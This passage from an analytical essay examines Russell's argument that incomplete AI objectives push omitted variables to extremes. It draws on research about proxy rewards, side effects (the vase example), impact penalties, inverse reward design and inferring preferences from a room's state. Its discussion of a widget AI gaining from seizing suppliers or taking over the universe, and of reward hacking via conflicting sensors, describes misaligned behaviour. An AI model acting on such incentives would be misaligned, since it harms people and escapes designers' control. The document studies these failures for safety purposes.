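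He also thinks compactness rules out too much. It fails for any value function with a lower bound, because every possible state is then worth at least that much, and the possible states extend downwards forever once the floors are set aside. For example, rescaling the value of happiness and beauty to fit between 0 and 1 breaks compactness without changing which states people prefer to which. The machine still ends up in the same corner, and people still regret it just as often.

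This second complaint is fair if the question is whether proxies do harm, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when the harm has no limit. If things can only get so bad, the harm has a limit by definition. Their condition is a good answer to their question but a poor answer to the everyday question of whether proxies do harm.

For the everyday question, Neth offers two conditions of his own. Minimal Balance holds if, in every possible state that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, a machine that fully optimises the proxy ends with all omitted attributes at their floors, so it misses the best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If so, optimising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than if the machine had done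 nothing.

Neth defends Actual Balance on the grounds that the present is at least somewhat well-rounded. An academic department that rewards publications, for example, may gain from a few more papers, but if the papers lose all significance, no number of them will make up for it. That's plausible for a department, but Actual Balance is slightly too strict as a general test. The recommender fails it, because a state with no diversity and 5.77 of everything else is worth 17.3, more than the starting 16. The same is true if well-being is missing instead. Yet the recommender still ends up below where it started, because it loses both diversity and well-being. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that today is better than every possible state in which *all* the omitted attributes are at their floors.

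When the starting point is bad enough, optimising the crude objective improves on it. If the recommender starts at (1, 1, 3, 3), a badly run platform worth 8 to its users, the same objective raises that value to 14.1. Neth defines an ideal loss, measured from the best possible state, and an actual loss, measured from the starting point. From (1, 1, 7, 7) the ideal loss is about 5.9 and the actual loss about 1.9. From (1, 1, 3, 3) the ideal loss is the same, but the actual loss is negative because people gain 6.1. If finding out and maximising what people really value uses up less value than the ideal loss, it's worthwhile whatever the starting point.

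### How hard the machine optimises

All of these results concern the long run, and Neth notes that the model doesn't determine how quickly a machine reaches it. If the recommender had stopped at a proxy score of 10, its designers would have been delighted.

How much a little restraint helps depends on the shape of the limit on speed (x) and care (y). Under the straight limit x + y ≤ 10, a robot that settles for 90 per cent of its top speed can keep only 1 unit of care. Under the curved limit x² + y² ≤ 100, the same robot can keep up to 4.4 units, because near top speed the curve allows a large gain in care for a small loss of speed.

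Restraint doesn't help if the machine is wasteful, though. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a robot that makes tiny gains on the attributes in its objective while destroying a huge amount of something else. Its score still rises because the proxy omits what it destroys. With such a robot, the only way to guarantee that people won't end up worse off is to switch it off at once. So they add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as its gains require. Under that assumption, and with a proxy built from the attributes with the highest sensitivities, they prove that the first small improvements in the score benefit people. This result is the theoretical basis for having people revise the proxy as the world changes.

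Another way to restrain a machine is to give it a modest target. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether the premise about extremes holds when a machine only has to reach ordinary values. Its example is an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and innovative ones 30, while dominating the widget industry yields 10,000 and taking over the universe yields 10⁶⁰. An AI that maximises widgets has every reason to take over the universe, but one that aims for 15 could run an efficient factory.

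But a factory's output varies, because suppliers are sometimes late and workers sometimes ill. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, so that 15 is perfect. Its expected score is then minus the variance of v, minus the squared distance between the average of v and 15. If the efficient factory averages 15 widgets with a variance of 4, its expected score is −4. An AI that seized its suppliers and built spare capacity might cut the variance to 0.01 and score −0.01. According to the post, the objective again favours an extreme, since a variance close to zero is highly unusual and the AI would benefit from controlling a good deal of the world to get it. The same is true of any score that peaks at 15, squared or not, because it penalises spread around 15.

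The argument is right that the AI has an incentive to seize control, but a modest target makes that incentive much smaller. The most this AI can gain by seizing control is 4 points, and the gains shrink as the variance approaches zero. If seizing the suppliers also risked losing the factory, the efficient factory might well be the better plan, whereas the AI that wants 10⁶⁰ widgets would accept a great deal of risk. So modest targets weaken the premise about extremes but don't quite defeat it.

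### Objectives that mention everything

Everything so far assumes, as Russell's sentence does, that the objective omits something. Neth objects that not every proxy is like that. He calls the kind in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model a subset proxy. A proxy can also include all the right attributes but in too simple a form, as when people value αx + βy but the designers use x + y because nobody knows the weights. Or it can include none of them and track something that is only correlated with what people value.

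Neth shows that Theorem 1 extends to this last kind. Its proof requires the proxy to rise with the attributes it mentions, but doesn't depend on what people value. Suppose people care only about x, but designers omit it and use y instead because the two usually rise together. Maximising y under a shared limit will then drive x to its floor. The correlation held while nobody was maximising y, but it breaks down because increasing y uses up the room for x.

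Theorem 1 does not apply to a proxy that includes every attribute people care about but weighs them wrongly, because such a proxy omits nothing. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and calls it a "tradeoff proxy". The machine cares about exactly the attributes people care about and, like people, always prefers more of each. It may differ from people only in how much of one attribute it will give up for another.

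Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customers' satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. On a fixed budget, it can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy cheaper ingredients and serve more. One objective that fits this description is highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as the budget allows and satisfaction is as low as it can go.

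The general result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of possible states in which you can't raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove, for a bounded set of possible states, that some tradeoff proxy leads to a value of η or less if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people. In effect, every state on the frontier is optimal under some objective that includes every attribute. Such an objective rules out pure waste, because the machine always ends up on the frontier, but the frontier may include states that people would hate.

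For the recommender, the worst frontier state is (10, 0, 0, 0), which is all revenue and has a value of 10. An objective that includes all four attributes but weights revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the others leads to a value of about 10.3. Including diversity and well-being at such low weights gains people almost nothing over an objective that includes only revenue.

Smaller mistakes in the weights can do little harm or a lot, depending on the limit. Suppose the recommender's objective counts revenue and engagement twice as heavily as diversity and well-being. It ends with 6.3 each of the first two and 3.2 each of the others, for a total value of about 19, close to the best possible 20. Under the curved limit, each further increase in one variable requires a larger cut in the others, so a moderate error in the weights leads to a moderate result. But if the robot whose speed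 and care share a straight limit of 10 has the objective 1.1x + y, it puts all ten units into speed, even though the objective weighs care only slightly less. With the limit x² + y² ≤ 100, the same objective would give it a speed of 7.4 and a care of 6.7.

So the number of variables an objective omits, Russell's n − k, doesn't determine how dangerous the objective is. Omitting a variable amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and a weight that is merely too low can produce the same result. If anything, this broadens Russell's warning. Listing more variables helps less than it seems to, because even a designer who listed everything people value would still have to weight each thing correctly relative to the others.

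How much broader depends on what Cross and colleagues prove. They show that bad proxies exist, but not that a designer or a training process is likely to produce one. The difference is clearest in another of their results, where training guarantees that the machine's values rarely differ from people's. For example, suppose two trains are approaching a junction with two switches. The best outcome is that both go straight, turning only one wastes time, and turning both causes a crash. An objective that agrees with people on three of the four outcomes and gives the crash the top score passes any test that allows disagreement on one outcome in four. In a version with continuously many states, they show that for any tolerance, however strict, some objective passes the test and has its maximum exactly at people's worst state. They construct it by adding a very thin spike to people's value function.

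They admit that the construction is "not particularly natural", and it is hard to see why training would produce one, since the spike would have to be in the worst possible place. Estimating how likely such failures are would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training tends to produce, which they don't have. They also show that when the objective mentions every attribute, total catastrophe, where optimisation drives value to the lowest level of any possible state, requires a rather odd set of possible states. They still recommend designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions rather than always taking the best.

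The evidence is better for omitted attributes. When compactness holds and the floors are low enough, Theorem 2 applies to *every* incomplete proxy, so the result doesn't depend on the designers choosing an unlucky one. This supports "often" far better than an existence proof does, but only for worlds that meet the theorem's conditions.

### What "often" depends on

Russell's "often" is therefore justified when the omitted variable competes with the objective under a shared limit, the machine optimises hard enough to use up that limit, and the variable can fall a long way before it reaches its floor. The first two conditions push the variable to an extreme, and the third makes that extreme disastrous rather than merely disappointing.

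The courtyard robot meets these conditions only weakly. Its short cut does harm the flowers, but it gains nothing from further damage, and the worst it can do is leave the flower bed bare. Russell's ocean example meets them much better. The chemical reaction uses up oxygen to reduce acidity, a system designed to make acidity as low as possible gains by continuing the reaction, and oxygen can fall far below the level people need to breathe.

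A more capable machine is likely to meet all of the conditions more often. It optimises harder almost by definition. It also finds more ways to turn one resource into another, so variables that used to be independent of its task start to compete with it. A variable's floor, the lowest value it can reach, depends partly on what the machine can do to it. A machine that can redesign ocean chemistry can change the atmosphere far more than a cleaning robot can, and "often" may understate how frequently it would push omitted variables to extremes.

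A machine can push an omitted variable to an extreme even if it knows what people value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot that kept every omitted attribute fixed would avoid the loss without estimating what those attributes are worth. The premise about extremes explains why an incomplete objective is dangerous, but it doesn't by itself favour Russell's remedy over keeping the omitted attributes fixed.

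## The vase: what a robot must know to leave it alone

Before a robot can keep the omitted variables fixed in an actual room, somebody has to decide what "fixed" means. Researchers usually work this out using the example of a vase.

In the example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over the vase in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract points for breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list and penalise every such disruption. They suggest that the designer really wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but common sense isn't a formula the designer can give the robot.

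### A few seconds are enough

The vase isn't an example of Russell's claim about extreme values, though it resembles one, because the robot gains nothing by breaking vases that aren't in its way. Suppose the robot scores 100 points for the box, minus one point per second, and the straight line takes 8 seconds while the way round the vase takes 11. Breaking the vase gains it 3 points. If the room held forty vases with only one on the line, the robot would break that one and leave the other thirty-nine alone, just as the delivery robot has no reason to dig up the rest of the flower bed. The robot with one processor, by contrast, gains from every further unit of care it gives up.

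The reply that a broken vase is at an extreme would be empty if a vase can only be whole or broken, because the vase would then be at an extreme whatever the robot does.

Whether the robot breaks the vase depends on where the vase stands. If it stood half a metre to the left, the same robot with the same objective would leave it intact. The harm is therefore easy to prevent once somebody has thought of it, because a penalty of 4 points is enough. Greater ability could make the harm less likely or more likely. An agile robot may lose almost nothing by going round the vase, while a precise planner may find that going through it saves a tenth of a second, which a clumsy planner would have missed.

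Indifference can still do plenty of damage. If something fragile stands on the best route once in a thousand trips, an indifferent robot that makes 200 trips a day will break something every five days on average. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it carried on with its cycle, though it gained nothing by doing so.

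The vase example supports Russell's premises that objectives leave things out and that designers can't list everything, and it shows that a robot can do harm without pushing anything to an extreme. It is weaker evidence for harm on the scale he fears, because an indifferent robot only ruins what is in its way. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that turning the earth into paperclips can also be seen as a side effect. That's true, but a machine that does this gets more paperclips from every further piece of the earth, so it is much more like the robot with one processor than the robot with the box.

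### A hired worker

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop assistance games, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, imagine a person doing the robot's job. Her contract matches the robot's reward exactly. It pays her a certain amount for each box she carries across and doesn't mention vases. When a vase turns up in her path, she still walks around it.

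They attribute this to unwritten terms in her contract. If she breaks the vase, the owner may charge her or fire her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel guilty or incompetent. Courts and customs fill the gaps in contracts, and she can predict how they would fill this one.

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts rarely do. An agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

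Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in reward functions. Nobody can think of everything, which is how the vase gets left out. Thinking of more takes time and money, so designers, like lawyers, stop at some point. Some things can't be included even when everyone has thought of them, because courts can't enforce terms that nobody can verify, and engineers can't use rewards that no known technique can teach a machine. Other gaps are deliberate. People who expect to learn more may plan to renegotiate, or to let a judge settle a question later, much as designers release a system intending to revise its reward. People also leave gaps for strategic reasons, such as hiding what they know. This last reason applies to AI only loosely, because designers don't bargain with their machines, although they sometimes withhold information from a learning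 system so that it copes better with new settings.

They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. This supports Russell's premise about designers better than his own argument does. He relies on people being unable to put their preferences into words, but even a perfectly articulate designer would lack the time and foresight to specify them all.

The comparison gives less support to Russell's remedy. The worker doesn't have to know what the owner thinks of the vase, which he might be glad to lose. She walks round it because she knows how people treat those who break other people's things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms and learning individuals' preferences as separate research programmes. Because norms vary so much, they want machines that can work out whatever norms they find, rather than machines with one community's norms built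 in. Such a robot would know a great deal about people, but it could avoid breaking the vase without a probability distribution over what its owner wants.

The worker also has a reason to care about the norms, because she can lose her job, but a robot has no such reason unless its designers give it one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving the robot a loss whenever it predicts that a community would judge an action wrongful. They propose this as a research agenda and don't build it.

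They also vary the example to show that "minimise your impact" isn't always right. The worker may have a deadline she can meet only by going through the vase. The boxes may hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery.

### Changing the vase

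Two simple rules might let a robot avoid side effects without knowing norms or preferences. The first is to leave everything except the task itself as it was when the robot started. The second is to leave everything except the task as it would have been without the robot. In a room where nothing else moves, the two rules are equivalent.

When a vase stands in the robot's path and there is a clear way round, both rules spare the vase. Daniel Filan's blog post *test cases for impact regularisation methods* starts with this case and says that almost any method meant to overcome side effects will handle it. The robot needs some facts, such as that vases break when boxes hit them, but it doesn't need to judge the vase's value. The rules work because, as Amodei and colleagues argue, the room may already reflect what people want, so disturbing it is more likely to make things worse than better.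 The designer can use this information about human preferences to choose the rule without giving it to the robot, although some robots can also learn from the intact vase themselves.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break at the end of the belt unless the robot takes it off. The robot is rewarded for doing so, but the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the vase afterwards. If the robot tries to keep the world as it was at the start, the vase stays whole. But if it tries to keep the world as it would have been without the robot, it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because without the robot the vase would have broken.

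A robot should sometimes undo its own effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. It should close the door behind it, because otherwise the wind may knock over a vase inside. They attribute the difference between this case and the vase on the belt to the purpose of the task. The open door is only a means to the shopping, whereas keeping the vase intact is the reason for taking it off the belt. To get both cases right, the robot has to know what its task is for. That is much less than knowing what its owner wants in general, but more than its reward contains.

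The belt case is harder if the robot is only passing on another errand. If its rule is to keep things as they are, it will stop to save the vase, which seems right. But Krakovna and colleagues also describe a belt in a sushi restaurant that carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and there the same rule would have the robot take the dish off the belt. If its rule is instead to act as if it were not there, it will leave the sushi alone but let the vase smash. The two cases are physically much alike, since in both an object reaches the end of the belt and is gone for good, but somebody wants to eat the sushi. Neither rule can capture that difference, though a designer could add a crude fact, such as that people like eating food and dislike breakages.

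If the owner orders the robot to smash the vase, the robot's objective already includes smashing it. If he would merely be pleased to see it smashed, leaving it alone does little harm, since he can smash it himself. Rules against side effects become dangerous when someone urgently needs the vase broken. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the example of breaking a vase to save a life, and concludes that an agent has to understand the value of everything in its environment compared with the importance of its objective.

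Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, simulated an emergency like this, based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent moves around a small grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 0.01 per step, with no reward for sparing vats or saving people. When the occupied vat stood on the shortest route, an agent with only this reward smashed it and freed the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes at the end of training. Adding a penalty for side effects cut the rescues to 0.3 per cent. The agent without the penalty had freed the person only because the vat was in its way, and it rescued nobody when the vat stood off the route.

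The researchers then added a term that scores the trapped person's situation using what the agent has learned from getting stuck in vats itself. With both this term and the penalty, the agent rescued the person 99.8 per cent of the time in both layouts. This shows that a rule against side effects isn't enough in an emergency, but not that the agent must know the value of everything around it. The extra term relies on one assumption, that a vat is as bad for a person as for the agent. That assumption happens to be true, but it wouldn't help the agent decide how to treat a sacred vase.

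Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that a side effect is an impact the agent doesn't need for its objective. If a vase blocks the only doorway, the robot has to do something to it. If the robot can lift the vase out of the way and put it back, it doesn't need to know anyone's preferences. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) has a similar puzzle, in which the agent can push a box but not pull it. Pushing the box down is the shorter route but jams it in a corner for good, while pushing it to the right takes longer and leaves it movable. To choose well, the agent has to know which moves it can undo, but it doesn't need to know who likes the box.

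The definition fails if the robot can only get through by breaking the vase, because it would allow a robot to destroy a museum piece to deliver a box of staples. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking a vase on the shortest path with breaking eggs for an omelette. They use an impact penalty large enough to outweigh a small gain but not a large one. Suppose the robot with the box loses 3 points by going round the vase, and an omelette is worth 50. With any penalty between 3 and 50, a robot would spare the vase but break the eggs, and a designer could easily choose such a penalty without knowing anything about the vase. But if the delivery is worth 50 and the only route runs through a vase worth either 5 or 5,000, no single penalty is right for both vases. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that this kind of trade-off requires feedback from users, because it depends on how much harm they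 will tolerate.

In a wholesaler's warehouse with a thousand identical vases, a robot should still go round one if the detour takes 3 seconds. If the detour takes an hour, and an hour of the robot's time costs £36 while the vase sells for £2, the owner would rather lose the vase. To handle this case, the designer only needs to enter a price for the vase, which roughly summarises what people want.

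Having many vases also makes it harder to say what counts as a change. If the robot only records whether the warehouse contains any vases, it registers no change until the last one breaks. If it tracks each vase separately, replacing a broken vase with an identical one still counts as a change. A wholesaler wouldn't mind that change, but the owner of an heirloom would. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about a spinning fan, which is constant or constantly changing depending on how you describe it. The penalty should also grow with the damage. Krakovna and colleagues show that some measures give the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so a robot that has already broken one gets no further penalty for breaking the rest.

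| Version | Leave things as they are | Act as if not there | Does it take the owner's preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the path, with a way round | Right | Right | No |
| On a belt, and the task is to take it off | Right | Wrong: the robot puts it back | No, but the robot must know what the task is for |
| On a belt, and the robot is on another errand | Right for the vase, wrong for the sushi | Wrong for the vase, right for the sushi | Yes, or a designer's general rule about food and breakages |
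| Owner wants it smashed | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| In the only doorway, and the robot can put it back | Right | Right | No |
| In the only doorway, and the robot must break it | No clear answer | No clear answer | Yes |
| One of a thousand, short detour | Right | Right | No |
| One of a thousand, very long detour | Wrong | Wrong | A price may be enough |

Provisionally, the knowledge claim and the uncertainty claim are both false for some versions of the vase example. If the robot has a harmless way to do its job and nothing else is about to change, it can leave the vase alone without any view about what people want. If other things are changing, the two rules can conflict, and if every plan does some harm, someone has to decide what matters more.

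Often a designer can supply what the robot must know, using a price list or a few facts about food. But two owners could have the same vase in the same doorway and the same box to deliver, and want opposite things. The robot couldn't work out which owner it was working for by measuring the room.

A robot can sometimes recognise these cases before it knows anyone's preferences. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which the robot first looks for a plan that changes none of the features it is unsure about. If there is no such plan, it asks a person which of those features it may change. It would go round the vase in its path without asking, but would ask about the one in the doorway. It would also walk past the child in the vat, because that plan changes none of those features either.

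## How uncertainty about preferences protects what the objective omits

Being uncertain about a vase's value to its owner doesn't by itself stop a robot from breaking it. Suppose a robot can save 1 point by driving through a vase instead of going round it. As far as the robot knows, the owner is equally likely to value the vase at +10 or, perhaps because it was an unwanted gift, at −10. Breaking it is worth 1 − 10 = −9 if he likes it and 1 + 10 = 11 if he dislikes it, an average of 1. Going round it is worth 0, so a robot that maximises expected value breaks the vase.

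The robot would act the same way if its objective omitted the vase, because the two possible values average to 0, which is also the weight of anything an objective leaves out.

Now suppose the robot can ask the owner, and that interrupting him loses it 0.5 points. If he likes the vase, the robot goes round it and gains nothing. If he dislikes it, the robot breaks it and gains 11. The average gain is 5.5, or 5 after subtracting the interruption, so the robot asks. Without an answer, it would break the vase and lose 9 points half of the time, so it should be willing to lose up to 4.5 points to get one.

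### Why uncertainty averages out

The same thing happens in any decision where the robot can't learn more about human preferences. The robot scores a plan by averaging its value under each possible set of preferences, weighted by probability. Each value is a sum of rewards, so the robot gets the same score if it first averages the possible reward functions with the same weights and then scores the plan once. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell concedes that the robot can average this way when nothing can resolve its uncertainty.

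He adds that the shortcut is invalid when more evidence may arrive. A robot that had replaced the two possible owners with their average would be certain that the vase was worth 0. No answer could change its plan, so asking a question would lose half a point for no benefit. A robot that keeps the possibilities separate can plan to choose its action based on the answer, and an average objective can't capture the value of such a plan.

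The evidence can also come later. Suppose the owner is out, and the robot will learn tomorrow what he thinks of the vase. If it goes round the vase today, it gives up the 1 point but can still break the vase tomorrow if he dislikes it. That option is worth 5 points on average, because there is a 50% chance that the robot will use it and the owner will gain 10. The robot loses the option if it breaks the vase today. If it could mend vases perfectly without losing any points, it would have no reason to wait.

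The robot goes round the vase even if it will never learn the owner's taste. It only needs to know that he can break vases but can't mend them. If he can easily smash a vase he dislikes, the robot gains only its 1 point by breaking it for him, since he would have got rid of it anyway. It still loses 9 points by breaking one he likes. Breaking the vase therefore averages −4 points, so the robot avoids it.

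### A prior that expects change to be bad

Amodei and colleagues think that disturbing the environment is more likely to make things worse than better. They propose giving the agent a prior distribution over reward functions that reflects this, instead of a single reward function. This could give the agent a reason to avoid large effects, but they offer it as an idea to explore and don't test it. They also note the difficulty that somebody has to define the baseline from which to count changes.

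In the vase example, the robot only needs to think there is more than a 55 per cent chance that the owner likes the vase to go round it without asking. If breaking the vase would save 8 points instead of 1, the robot would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the owner likes it.

But if the robot can't ask, only the vase's average value matters. At 60 per cent that average is 2, and the robot would behave the same way if it were certain the vase was worth 2. The designers could have got the same result with a fixed penalty of 2 for breaking it. So the vase is safe because the designers judged that change tends to be bad, which fits the information claim much better than the uncertainty claim. Uncertainty adds something only when the robot can learn. At 60 per cent, asking is worth 0.4 × 11 − 0.5 = 3.9, because the owner may still want the vase gone, whereas a robot with a fixed penalty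 would never ask.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, model why the average change might be bad. The squares of a 48 by 48 grid represent possible states of the world. People like one random square best and another random square least. Before a machine arrives, they have moved the world close to their favourite square, and they will usually keep moving it closer if left alone. Without the machine, the expected value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would still make. If the world instead follows a path unrelated to their preferences, it is as likely to end up near the worst square as near the best, and the expected value is 0. An indifferent machine could therefore wipe out everything people had built up.

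The model assumes that the present is good, so this doesn't show that it is. Marklund and colleagues call their exact numbers "quite arbitrary" and mention a contrived exception in which human activity tends to make things worse. Smaller-scale versions of that exception are less contrived. For example, people have polluted many rivers, and a robot that assumed every inherited state was good would be wary of cleaning them up.

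### Learning from a lived-in room

A pessimistic prior that designers write in advance treats an heirloom and an eyesore alike. A robot can do better by looking at the room, because an owner who hated a vase would probably have got rid of it. Suppose that each day he has a 10 per cent chance of throwing out a vase he dislikes and a 0.1 per cent chance of accidentally breaking one he likes. If the robot starts at even odds that he likes the vase and learns that it has survived one day, the chance that he likes it rises to 52.6 per cent. After two days it is 55.2 per cent, just enough for the robot to go round the vase without asking. After twenty days it is 89 per cent.

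Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. A robot has to reach a purple door in a room where a person, Alice, has been living. There is a vase in the way, and the robot's stated reward mentions only the door. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The designers describe each state with a few features, such as the number of broken vases and whether somebody is standing on a carpet. A reward function gives each feature a weight.
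2. For a candidate reward function, the algorithm models how Alice would have behaved for a set number of steps before the robot arrived. She nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and acts almost at random when there is little to choose between them.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which she could have left the room as the robot finds it.
4. It adjusts the weights to make that total as high as possible, allowing for a prior over the weights. The robot then plans with a weighted sum of this inferred reward and its stated one.

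If Alice hadn't minded breaking vases, many of her likely routes would have gone through this one. The vase is therefore more likely to be intact if she did mind, so the algorithm gives broken vases a negative weight.

Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with a robot that followed only its stated reward, and with two penalties that need no preference model. One penalises any change in the features, and the other penalises making states of the world unreachable.

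| Environment | Stated reward alone | Penalty for any change | Penalty for unreachable states | Learning from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The same, with a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, but a stated reward of zero | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions the train | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
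| Train needs a battery, and the reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase in the robot's path but far from Alice's | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that penalised any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery test, the learning robot saw a working train and one battery gone. It inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, since the evidence hardly distinguishes these explanations. It behaved correctly even though its inference was partly wrong. In the apple test, it saw two apples in a basket and went on picking, though nobody had asked it to. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

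The last row is a problem for Russell's "minimally invasive" claim, which he credits to this paper. In the far-away test, the vase survived only because Alice never went near it, so its survival was no evidence about her wishes. The algorithm gave the vase a weight near zero, and the robot walked through it. The robot had spared the other vase because the algorithm inferred that Alice cared about it.

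The robot did better when it had less information about the past. When it had no information about where in the room Alice had started, it had to consider routes on which she would have met the vase, and it left the vase alone. But this uncertainty was about her past movements. The algorithm returned a single best estimate of her preferences, and the robot acted as if that estimate were correct. Shah and colleagues also tried a version that produces a full probability distribution over her preferences, but it was slower and noisier, and they still reduced the distribution to its mean. Their results are good evidence that information about preferences can protect a vase, but they don't show that remaining uncertainty about them does.

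The tests used small grid worlds with hand-written features, and the robot had an accurate model of how the world worked. The algorithm in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these limits by learning the features and learning to simulate human actions backwards in time. From a single state, it could reproduce a particular skill in simulated robot control. This setting is harder than the grid worlds, but reproducing a skill is a different problem from avoiding damage.

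Another limitation matters more for Russell's argument because it applies to oxygen, the variable that the delegates forget in his ocean example. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so an algorithm that looks for the results of human choices wouldn't infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues consider this unimportant for household robots but possibly important for more capable systems.

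### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the objective itself as evidence about preferences. In its example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then comes to an area with lava, which she never thought about, and it may drive straight in if it follows her reward literally.

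The method treats her reward function as evidence of what she wants, written with particular maps in mind. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she would like on those maps. The probability that she states the weights w̃ when her true weights are w* is proportional to exp(β w* · φ̃), where φ̃ is the feature totals that a robot following w̃ would expect to collect on the training map, and β measures how good a designer she is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over w* from w̃.

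The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the true weight on lava doesn't affect what reward Alice would have written. The robot learns a lot about dirt and grass from her reward, but its prior about lava doesn't change.

Being uncertain about lava still doesn't keep the robot out of it. If the weight on lava could equally well be −10, 0 or +10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward drives in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say in an appendix that planning this way would ignore "the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". So their robot draws a sample of possible weights and chooses the route that scores best under the least favourable of them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes such policies as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. In both versions,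 the caution comes from a planning rule the designers added, and the uncertainty determines where that rule applies.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If an intact vase counts as 0, breaking it is worth −9 at worst and going round it is worth 0, so the robot goes round. If a broken vase counts as 0 instead, breaking it is worth 1 for certain and leaving it intact is worth −10 at worst, so the robot breaks it. The owner's possible preferences are the same in both cases. A robot that maximises the average doesn't have this problem, because moving the zero changes every plan's score by the same amount. Choosing the reference point is another form of Amodei and colleagues' question about the baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the features the robot would have collected in training worked best. They expect the right choice to depend on the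 situation.

The experiments used maps with 5 per cent lava and counted how often the robot entered it. When the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, the method avoided lava reliably. It also coped better with a kind of reward hacking, in which lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. A harder version had no lava feature, only 50 numbers for each square. Alice fitted her reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, and the results were about as good as in the simple version. When she used a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier had a fair chance of mistaking some lava for the target.

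This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot that plans for the worst would also go round a vase that its owner almost certainly hates if even one of its sampled reward functions gave the vase a positive value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

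### Possibilities the robot rules out

In the ask-or-break example, asking loses 0.5 but prevents a loss of 9 if the owner likes the vase, so it is worth asking only if the chance that he likes it is at least 5.6 per cent. If the designers set that chance at 3 per cent, the robot breaks the vase without asking and never gets the answer that would have corrected it. If they set it at zero, even an answer wouldn't change the robot's estimate, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the weight of the evidence, and the result stays zero. The robot is more careful when the stakes are higher. If the owner might value the vase at 10,000, a chance of about 1 in 20,000 is enough to make it ask.

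Russell's own result includes this condition. He writes that a robot in an assistance game has non-negative value to people under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of possibilities that have nonzero probability under the prior.

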